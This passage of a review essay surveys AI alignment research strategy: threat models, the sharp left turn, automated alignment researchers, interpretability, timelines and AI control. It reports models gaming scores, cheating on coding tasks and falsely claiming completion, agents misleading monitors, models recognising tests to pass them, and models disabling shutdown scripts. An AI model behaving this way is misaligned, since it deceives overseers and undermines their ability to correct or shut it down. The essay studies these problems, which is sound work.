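| Pre-training alone creates a misaligned system | 5–10% | 1–5% | Nothing aimed at it in particular |
| RL brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has appeared, but only in forms that are easy to detect | Interpretability, introspective honesty, character training |
| RL on long tasks creates an agent with long-term goals | 20–25% | Has barely appeared, and remains the most worrying | Model organisms, generalisation science, "one-shotting" alignment |

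Hubinger lowered the estimate for pre-training because much larger models have continued to act as predictors of text, without goals of their own, as he and his co-authors argued in 2023 they would. He gave no new figures for the other threats. The three could occur together, so the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on the chance that at least one proves catastrophic. That limit was 35–50% in 2024. If the other two estimates are unchanged, the revision lowers it only to 31–45%, because most of the good news was about pre-training, the threat that already worried him least.

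A persona is a character the model can play. So far, misaligned personas have been easy to catch because they state their bad intentions in their written reasoning and misbehave in invented scenarios. Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. A weak model can imitate the scheming AI of science fiction but imitates a real superintelligence poorly, so RL favours the fictional persona. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well and will score higher when it does. If the persona it settles on is misaligned, that persona may be much better at hiding its misalignment.

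Hubinger argues for interpretability because looking inside a model might still provide feedback after its behaviour stops being informative. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is not clear that it can better avoid thinking about the test while it acts. The risk that a model is only acting aligned is also a reason to train models to report their intentions honestly. Many researchers hope to read those intentions in a model's written reasoning, but Hubinger thinks that would work in general only by accident.

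Character training is meant to leave a margin for error. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents describing an AI that exploits its scoring system in many ways. They then rewarded the model for some of those behaviours, and it picked up the rest without reward. Hubinger hopes developers can use the same method for good traits by describing a whole good character and rewarding the parts they can check, so that the model learns the other parts too.

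Companies have a financial incentive to train AIs on long tasks, such as running a business for months, and a system doing such a task benefits from gathering resources and influence. Hubinger expects enough of this training to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, so they would behave well until deployment. Training that rewards results would then have no bad behavior to correct, and the hidden goals could drift in any direction.

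Companies have done little training of this kind so far, so researchers cannot study the threat in ordinary models. Hubinger proposes building model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned. Because researchers introduce the misalignment themselves, they know what a correct test should find, and they can try ways of removing it. Generalisation science would use the results to predict which training produces which kind of model. One of its tools, influence functions, estimates which training examples led to a given behaviour. Hubinger hopes that model organisms and generalisation science will together let developers trust a training run whose result they cannot check, which he calls one-shotting alignment. Even failed attempts would provide evidence to help convince others that the problem is real.

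Leike and Hubinger disagree about how likely the good results of 2025 would have been if alignment were hard. A hypothetical researcher starts out thinking alignment is equally likely to be about as hard as the steam engine or as hard as Apollo, and that the results had a 90% chance of appearing in the easier case. If they had only a 10% chance in the harder case, she should now be 90% confident that alignment is easy. If they had a 60% chance in the harder case, she should be only 60% confident. These numbers are invented, but Hubinger's argument supports something like the 60% chance, because he would expect early success in either case.

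### Soares: why a sharp break favours theory

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), rejects the common belief that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult. He calls it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", and he thinks provable guarantees of safety are a silly goal. He is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the part he considers central, which is how to keep an AI's goals fixed through the "sharp left turn" that Martin assumes beyond level 7. His argument runs as follows:

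1. At some point an AI will start to generalise far beyond its training. It will master fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the world, without needing practice in each.
2. Abilities will generalise because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
3. Nothing comparable will pull the AI's goals towards what its developers want. An excellent thinker can use its skill for almost any goal.
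4. Good behaviour learned earlier will therefore tend to break. Survival helps with most goals, for example, so trained willingness to shut down will come under pressure.
5. Tests on weaker systems will have given little warning, and people will not have long to experiment with the stronger ones before an accident kills them.
6. Researchers therefore need to understand, before the break, how to direct a highly capable mind at a chosen goal.

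His evidence for the break is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, so it gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex. Once humans could reason about genes, they kept those tastes rather than adopting gene-spreading as their goal, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without spreading their genes.

He thinks tests would not help, because systems trained in games and simulations could follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly before the jump. After it, their new abilities would carry over to the outside world, but their acceptance of shutdown would not.

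Soares applies this argument to other people's research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He writes the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them. He objects that a plan to train truthful AI assumes developers can already keep a powerful system directed at one chosen thing, which they could not yet do even for a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Another plan trains a second system to report what the main AI knows. He expects this plan to fail when the main AI develops concepts that the second system cannot read, much as a brain scanner designed for apes would be little use for following a person's thoughts about topology.

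Soares wants more interpretability research but makes a similar objection to it. To solve the central problem, the tools would have to keep working after the jump and give people enough understanding to redirect the system, which would itself have to be designed to allow this. His objection challenges Hubinger's hope that interpretability can take over when behavioural tests fail. Soares is more sympathetic to John Wentworth's search for a format that the concepts of any mind would share. He doubts it will succeed, but if it did, people might be able to find a concept inside an alien mind and track it as the mind changed.

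Critics dispute several parts of the argument. One of the imaginary researchers in the post objects that natural selection never tried to align anyone, whereas human developers can look for bad goals and train against them, so a little cleverness may be enough. Soares accepts that this is an advantage but has seen no specific idea that he expects to keep working after the jump.

Another imaginary objector says that every step of training teaches a model both how to succeed and what to value, so its abilities and values should improve together. Soares replies that much of what makes modern humans capable comes from culture and textbooks, which genes do not encode. A powerful AI might likewise gain most of its ability from its own thinking and learning, outside the training that shapes its values. His argument is much weaker if companies continue to get most new ability from training they direct.

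In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that humans made their leap for reasons specific to evolution: culture suddenly let people accumulate abilities orders of magnitude faster than genes could. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* includes a passage in which Pope considers how AI progress might speed up through AI-driven advances in capabilities and through systems that learn as they explore. He argues that neither would produce so sudden a change, and that researchers can already experiment on early forms of both. If he is right, experiments on current models are informative.

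In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Steven Byrnes says optimists argue that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful will keep that motivation in a wide range of new situations, while pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation in the first place. These are separate questions, so both sides could be right. The urgent task would then be to find out what motivates a model, which is close to Hubinger's programme.

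It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Soares wrote in 2022 that an AI's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him, and that progress on "alignment" measures would create a false sense of security. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability with no sharp break, or if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model. The smooth progress that Garriga-Alonso describes should therefore be some evidence against his view, but Soares did not say which levels he meant, so nobody can say how much. He also concedes that people who doubt the problem now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early warning he expects has already appeared.

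Even someone who accepts every premise has to ask whether theory can succeed, because a sharp break would make theory necessary without making good theory easier to recognize. Researchers can check an experiment by running it again, but they can often check an account of agency or goals only by argument. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that people have a weak record of judging such work, with disagreements in philosophy and politics that persist for generations.

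### Aligning a researcher instead of a superintelligence

Leike argues that people need only align an automated alignment researcher "well enough" that they trust it to do alignment research better than they would. It must also be as good as they are at that research. Alignment researchers can check its work because it is in their own field. If people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a model of equal ability, and it could do so faster.

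By January 2026 Leike thought this was close. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, conducting audits, reading most of the transcripts and running standard experiments with little help. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models had passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, the managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

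Choosing which questions deserve attention is a fuzzy task, and Leike admits that automation may stall there. He suggests that models could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. Many areas also have a usable metric. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for instance, a weak model supervises a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of the performance gap between them the strong model closes.

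Carlsmith supplies the logic behind the lower standard. He uses "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product", Leike's phrase) to mean AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so

P(people can build an alignment MVP) ≥ P(people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided)

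Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by the right-hand side, but now thinks that was the wrong question. Changing the question in this way can greatly change a researcher's estimate without any new experimental result.

Soares's argument makes this less reassuring. He objects to a related plan, relying on many narrow AI services, because he thinks the services will either be too weak to matter or contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem. The same dilemma could apply to an automated researcher. If the ability to solve alignment arrives only after the sharp break, people would have to solve the central problem before such a researcher could help with it. Carlsmith expects that AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, so someone would probably have had such a researcher available for a while beforehand.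 It would still be uncertain whether anyone could get honest work out of it.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work can be judged by a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people argue over what an experiment means but can run another. Conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall case for safety, can't be checked in either way. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to test better ways of judging the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP can be built without a major conceptual advance. The plan could still fail if models sabotage their research, if there are too few good examples to train on, or if companies do not give the finished AI researcher enough time and computing power.

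Hubinger thinks handing over the hard parts is a very good plan but gives four reasons why people must work on them too:

- Automation will be gradual, so alignment research may still need a great deal of human work when the hard problems arrive.
- People have to align the automated researcher itself, which may require solving some of those problems.
- People who have not worked on the hard parts will not know what they are automating and cannot judge whether the researcher does it well.
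- The researcher may need a long time, and a race between companies may not allow it.

He lists automation alongside the other lines of work because he wants the automated researcher to be good at those in particular, and he doubts that progress on easier problems will give it that ability.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with the plan. He accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the growing stakes. He argues that the field needs repeated experiments on honesty, monitoring and large groups of agents, rather than one clever idea that an AI could supply. In his view, AI can help with these experiments but cannot make them unnecessary. He expects companies to keep deploying their models in riskier settings in the meantime.

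### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the plan could end in disaster even if no model tries to sabotage it. In their scenario, each generation of AI agents helps to estimate whether the next is safe, and an overconfident estimate leads people to deploy a misaligned system. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here they may be discovered too late.

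Training makes this worse because it rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. Some errors will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite current behaviour as a warning. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors of this kind.

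Individually correct results can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned model. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that one shared flaw defeats every test, all five will miss it in at least one case in ten. Agents built from the same model share training and ways of reasoning, so shared flaws are likely, though how likely is hard to measure.

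Copies of one model may repeat the same mistake, which weakens Leike's proposal to have models repeat important experiments. A commenter under his post added that research requires judgement throughout, even in choosing which results to plot and which patterns to mention. People therefore cannot isolate the parts that need judgement and check only those. Neither objection rules out automating research, but both favour early work on scalable oversight and generalisation, since the agents must learn to do well at tasks that their trainers cannot assess.

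### An experiment with automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which directly tests part of the plan. Anthropic's blog gives it a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The team chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy), and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model.

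An agent reads a survey of earlier research, proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it. The agents share their results and repeat the cycle for up to 48 hours.

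For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is zero if any one figure is zero, so a method cannot win by greatly improving one benchmark and leaving another unchanged. The scoring program also disqualifies methods that clearly reduce the model's general abilities.

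The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with their best methods also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with an automated auditor called Petri, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, so the result depends on having several good measures of the same failure.

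The agents outperformed human researchers, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method won every time. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. It is more telling that agents did no better when the team gave them a human idea to start from.

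The team also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one, as the larger plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. This closed 65% of the gap on Petri in 60 hours with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score, while Anthropic's full training has to address much more than these ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further RL on other tasks, where Hubinger expects the worst problems to start.

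The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. The cheats were fairly easy to catch because the agents usually wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that optimized harder for high scores could tamper with the scoring.

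The experiment supports Leike's claim that AI can already do useful alignment research when there is a metric to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), found the same for weak-to-strong generalisation, where agents also outperformed human researchers. Neither study shows that agents can find a failure that has no benchmark, or judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during days of agentic work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive, so automated alignment research could fall behind automated capabilities research. Hubinger would want to know whether agents can do the work on his list, but the ten failures are mostly of the kind he already expected developers to handle.

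### Misbehaviour in newer models

Leike's near-zero figure is for agentic misalignment in Claude, and newer models still misbehave in other ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite cheating on impossible coding tasks by a later Claude model than those Leike described. Anthropic also reports that Claude can cheat in research by taking test answers from a remote server and selecting favourable results.

These findings should lower confidence that simple interventions work equally well on every kind of misbehaviour. An audit of one model in one conversation may also miss what many agents do together. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which strengthens Barak's case for alignment work on large groups of agents.

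The cheating is weaker evidence for the threat Hubinger considers most serious, because it looks more like the familiar problem of breaking rules to raise a score than a plan to gain lasting power. He expects developers to train away these simpler failures, so the cheating's persistence is slight evidence against his optimism about the easy part of the problem.

It matters more for the plan to automate alignment research, because an automated researcher also works towards a score, often as one of several agents, and the people relying on it need that score to reflect real progress. Cheating was rare in the August experiment, but the agents had tasks on which they could make progress without cheating. Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. That makes secure scoring and monitoring of agents more urgent, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

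Evidence that agents cheat on tests barely affects Soares's argument. The cheating is compatible with either a sharp break or gradual improvement in the future, so it gives little reason to move towards or away from foundational theory. Whether it favours Leike's or Hubinger's estimate depends largely on how hard it is to remove. If a modest amount of new training data removes it, the problem will resemble Anthropic's trouble with blackmail in 2025. If it returns in each stronger model, or disappears only when the model can tell it is being tested, Hubinger's estimate will look better than Leike's.

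## How remaining time changes which research can pay off

A researcher can be right about what alignment needs and still choose a project that will finish too late. If Soares is right that people need a theory before a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a theory finished a year after the jump would be useless. Researchers therefore have to weigh what a project would achieve against the chance that it will be ready in time.

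### The lead-time calculation

Lead time is the time between starting a line of work and using its results. A researcher can estimate a project's value as

value = *p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *E*

Here *p* is the chance that researchers finish the project and developers adopt it in time, and *E* is how much good the project does if that happens. The last term covers work that is not ready but still does a fraction *r* of that good.

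Suppose two projects cost the same. One is a quick effort to improve a test for a known kind of misbehaviour, and the other is a slow effort to develop a theory of how training gives a model its goals.

| | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if ready in time | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of being in time, longer timeline | 90% | 30% |
| Value | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Chance of being in time, shorter timeline | 80% | 15% |
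| Value | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value on the shorter timeline if unfinished work keeps a tenth of its effect | 0.82 | 0.94 |

On the longer timeline, the slow project is worth more, even though it probably won't be ready in time. Shortening the timeline cuts the quick project's value by a ninth and the slow project's by half, so the quick project becomes worth more although beliefs about how hard alignment is haven't changed.

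The slow project leads again in the last row, where unfinished work keeps a tenth of its effect. A tenth of the slow project's effect is 0.4, and the project has an 85% chance of being unfinished, so this adds 0.34 to its value. In this example, the slow project leads whenever unfinished work keeps more than about 6% of its effect. The choice can therefore depend on a small fraction that is very hard to estimate.

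Beliefs about difficulty affect the value a researcher assigns to *E*. Someone who is sure that only a new theory could align AGI would give the quick project an effect near zero, and would not consider it the better choice however short the timeline. Remaining time changes the choice mainly for people who think both projects might help.

Companies also need time to adopt new methods. If a company takes eighteen months to build a new method into its training, one finished a year before AGI will be too late. This favours methods that fit the way companies already build models.

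### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that it can be worth advancing a field that would take people decades to finish, even in the last years or months before takeoff. If AI systems take over much of alignment research, someone will have to tell them what to work on, and a partly developed agenda helps people do that. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of which questions matter. Nesov has in mind agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), rather than control and the interpretability of language models, which more plausibly have uses soon anyway.

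His argument can hold even if long timelines are unlikely, as long as *r* is large enough. *r* is roughly the product of three things: the chance that capable AI researchers exist while there is still time to use their results, the chance that someone puts them to work on the agenda, and the share of the agenda's effect that they would not have achieved without the human head start. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50%, *r* is 10%, as in the table.

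The head start is most valuable if AI systems are good at developing ideas but poor at choosing them. If they could reconstruct the agenda in an afternoon, the human work would add almost nothing. If they were bad at all conceptual work, they could not finish what people had started.

Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about who would put AI to work on a neglected agenda. One thought the leaders of AI companies would decide, or AI agents they defer to. On this view, researchers should put more effort into gaining credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their agenda would help, since otherwise nobody may ever pursue it. Another replied that no company has a lasting lead, so as long as one of them sells access to its best models, outsiders can use those models for whatever research they like.

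One reply was that companies have far more computing power than outsiders and may spend it on their own research. Another was that if progress accelerates, a company only 90 days behind the leader could have models as far behind the leader's in ability as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4, so access to its models might not be enough.

A more sceptical commenter guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten. In the example, the slow project still leads if this means that an unfinished agenda keeps a tenth of its effect, but it loses badly if the project's whole value falls to a tenth, from 1.2 to 0.12. The same commenter pointed out that theory takes time away from work on current models or policy, and that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research, in which case *r* would be negative.

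This commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have spent years on theory will naturally look for a reason to continue when timelines shorten. A harsher critic called the argument "cope" and added that the AI receiving the agenda may be misaligned.

Nesov's argument may be correct even if its convenience makes it suspect. But people could use it to defend almost any project. One reader asked whether it would cover an attempt to emulate a human brain without scanning one, and another replied that people still have to tell good ideas from bad.

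One way to check for rationalisation is to see whether accepting the argument changes how a researcher works. A theorist who cites Nesov but changes nothing has more reason to worry that they are rationalising. Researchers who expect a successor to continue their work should put more effort into stating the problem clearly and recording failed attempts. A commenter thought the most important things to prepare were a way to verify a proposed solution and evidence about whether the approach can work.

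### Google DeepMind's interpretability pivot

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to problems it can test on current models. The team now starts with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal.

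Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers measured how the network's internal activity differed between a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this. The result is a reason to be cautious about the near-zero rates that Leike reports from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

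The team changed course partly because it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It is unsure when AGI will arrive, but it considers arrival in the next two to five years likely enough to particularly value work that would help by then. It sees scenarios with such short timelines as the most important to influence. They are also among the easiest to study, because the first dangerous systems would probably resemble current language models.

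The team also changed direction because of disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The team hoped each feature would match a concept people recognise. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a 2025 talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team kept improving a score for how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but nobody knew what a better score would let them do.

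The team had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Completely reverse-engineering a network still seemed far away, partly because networks compensate when researchers disable one component, which makes it hard to tell what that component did.

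Better models also made new experiments possible. Before 2025, researchers had almost never seen models behave differently because they recognised a test, so they could only theorise about it. The team would still postpone some problems, such as detecting deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. It thinks this will be extremely important, but it knows too little about what such models will look like to study them productively.

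To see how much of the pivot depends on time, we can split *p* into the chance that an approach works at all and the chance that, if it works, it is ready soon enough. In an invented example, full reverse-engineering has a 15% chance of being ready before AGI. If that is because it has a 60% chance of working and then a 25% chance of being in time, ten more years could help a great deal. More years would not help if it were certain to be in time but had only a 15% chance of working.

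The team's account suggests that time was not the deciding factor. The team would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress is made in shorter steps and is slower without feedback. If sparse autoencoders had beaten simpler tools in 2024, short timelines might even have been a reason to invest more in them. But the team cannot rule out that its old goal would succeed with more time and money, so someone with very long timelines could accept all its results and still keep pursuing that goal.

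An investigation of shutdown behaviour shows how quick the new kind of work can be. While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. This ruled out one alarming explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

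### Whether discoveries can have a plan in advance

The researcher Richard Ngo objected to this way of choosing research in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the most important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and that their effects on the world are nearly impossible to predict. Newton could not have predicted the effects of mechanics before working it out, nor could Darwin have predicted those of evolution. Ngo asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would succeed within ten years.

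If he is right, nobody can reliably estimate *E* for exploratory research, and the lead-time calculation will favour projects whose benefits are easy to describe. Most of the average value of curiosity-driven work may come from a few enormous successes that nobody would have included in an estimate.

However, his examples cannot show how often such work succeeds, because most people who followed their curiosity and found nothing have been forgotten. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline. Darwin could have published twenty years later and still been right about evolution, but an alignment method has to exist before the system it is meant to align.

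The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest insights and wants part of the field to do it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already do it because they enjoy it. As a compromise, it proposes that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a measurable task that shows whether they have found anything. They can continue exploring after that if they make a deliberate decision to.

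The way a small team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey works partly supports Ngo. The team often explores for a month or two without a precise goal and uses measurable tasks only to check what it has found. Its work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. But the team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, so almost any exploration may turn up something, and researchers without that access can expect to find less.

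Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that such work could be what prevents a catastrophe. Ngo then clarified that he doesn't think understanding intelligence from first principles is the only way to keep everyone from dying, and he puts the chance of doom below 50%. He wants principled research because people can know in advance whether it has worked, whereas engineering fixes may require luck and can do harm. Shah agreed that any of these efforts might backfire but thinks that together they substantially reduce the risk. Neither based his argument on when AGI will arrive, so a better forecast would not settle their disagreement.

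### Postponing work that AI will make cheaper

A researcher should sometimes delay a useful project. AI has improved faster at writing research code than at choosing what to research. A commenter on Nesov's post therefore advised delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little time compared with other work. In the meantime, researchers could do the parts that AI does less well, such as choosing research questions.

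Suppose that a project would take four years of engineering at today's speed, and that AI tools double a researcher's speed every year.

| | Start now | Start in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Finished after | 23 months | 27 months |
| Time spent working on it | 23 months | 15 months |

Waiting a year to start delays the result by four months but frees eight months for other work. Someone who starts now can adopt each new tool as it appears, so starting late can produce an earlier result only if early choices lock the project into old methods.

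The saving is worthwhile only if four months' delay does little harm and the researcher has something better to do with the free time. A result that people need for a decision next spring has little value if it arrives in the summer. The argument also depends on how quickly the tools improve. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents devised and tested many ways to correct misbehaviour within 48 hours, which supports postponing that sort of work. The experiment depended on benchmarks that people had already built.

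Some tasks take a long time no matter what tools people have, so they are poor candidates for delay. Another commenter on Nesov's post made this point about ageing research. AI may eventually do most of it, but collecting the data will still require following the same people for decades. In AI safety, persuading other researchers to take up an agenda, or winning the trust of a company that could use it, may be similarly slow. A working demonstration is often more convincing than a plan, so even engineering-heavy work is sometimes worth doing early.

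Researchers could also wait too long. Safety research may require the fewest resources just before AI becomes too powerful to control, but nobody can be sure of recognising that moment.

### What DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes about time

Shah and colleagues want methods that companies can apply quickly because AGI might arrive by 2030. They argue that forecasts disagree too much to rule that date out, though they do not predict it. In 2020, a model by Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, and two years later she moved it to 2040. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. Forecasters also have a poor record. A review of 95 predictions about AI found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from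 those of non-experts.

Shah and colleagues choose methods with a high *p* on short timelines, such as monitoring and training on cases where a model fails. They accept that some slower work, such as formal methods or the basic science of deep learning, might have a larger *E*.

The quick methods suit AI built much as companies build it now. Shah and colleagues expect much of their plan to lose its relevance if progress stalls, but the danger would shrink too. If a different kind of AI replaces the present one, many of their methods would no longer be appropriate. A longer timeline leaves more time for such a change, so it can make quick methods less valuable as well as making slow ones more valuable.

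The number of years left may also be a poor guide to how much research people and AI can do in them. Shah and colleagues consider a simple model in which AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power *c*. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, then

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *c*^*λ* *A*^(*λ* − *β* + 1)

Here *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *θ* is a constant. If *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough that growth in the model accelerates without limit. Shah and colleagues cite an estimated ratio of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for several other areas of software were above 1, but they were too uncertain to rule out values below 1. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth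 look too fast, and it holds the total supply of computing power fixed, which makes growth look too slow.

If growth did accelerate like this, the last year before a dangerous system might contain more research than the previous ten. Safety research could also produce results sooner, provided enough of the AI labour went to it. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They do not know whether this balance would last.

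They also postpone some problems because a safeguard is easier to design once people know how the dangerous ability will arise. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns new concepts while in use. In April 2025 they thought this was not an immediate concern because models were too weak at learning new skills during use. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version.

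One of the reasons for waiting has weakened in about fifteen months, although a high score on puzzles does not show that a model's goals drift. The plan also calls for researchers to keep monitoring this ability. Postponing a problem is safe only if someone notices when it becomes urgent and enough time remains to solve it.

### Control when alignment may come too late

If AGI is a few years away and nobody expects to have a reliable way of aligning it by then, slow research will probably not finish in time, and improvements to ordinary training may not be enough. Control suits this situation because it aims to get useful work from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Its proponents think companies could control the first AIs capable of transforming the world, and that this would not require a fundamental research breakthrough.

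Control is therefore likely to be ready in time, but it works only over a limited range of capability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger treats control as a second layer of defence in case people do not solve the hard problems in time. He hopes it will extend how long they can safely use an automated alignment researcher.

In the earlier example, if control gave people enough extra time to raise the slow project's chance from 15% back to 30%, the project's value would rise from 0.6 to 1.2. That gain of 0.6 is three-quarters of the quick project's value. Achieving it depends on someone using the extra time well, since control does not itself provide a way to align a stronger system.

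This is one reason Shah and colleagues put training an aligned model first and control second. They expect an aligned model to try its best when helping to align its successor. Safeguards can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they cannot make it try its best, and people may find it hard to tell whether its research is good.

John Wentworth takes this concern much further in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He distinguishes early transformative AI, at roughly human level, from superintelligence. Control research addresses deliberate deception by the early systems, which he thinks is a small part of the total risk. He expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, after people have relied on early AI to work out how to align it.

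In his typical disaster, an early AI that is not plotting anything produces what he calls "slop", research that looks convincing but is wrong. The company's alignment team accepts the false solution because it has little experience with problems specific to superintelligence and cannot safely build one as a test. The company then goes ahead with building superintelligence. In other versions, the company never asks the AI for alignment research, or its managers adopt a simplified version that does not work. Proving that the early AI was not deceiving anyone would not prevent any of these outcomes.

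He also doubts that lessons from controlling early systems will carry over to superintelligence, and notes that many control researchers do not expect them to. He thinks adding intermediate generations of AI does not remove the problem, because each generation would have to solve alignment for the next.

A small share of the risk can still deserve a large share of the effort if it is easier to reduce. In Wentworth's two-stage picture,

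P(survival) = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the risk from early AI and *b* is the later risk from superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10%. One budget could pay for control research that halves *a*, or for alignment research that lowers *b* by 2 percentage points.

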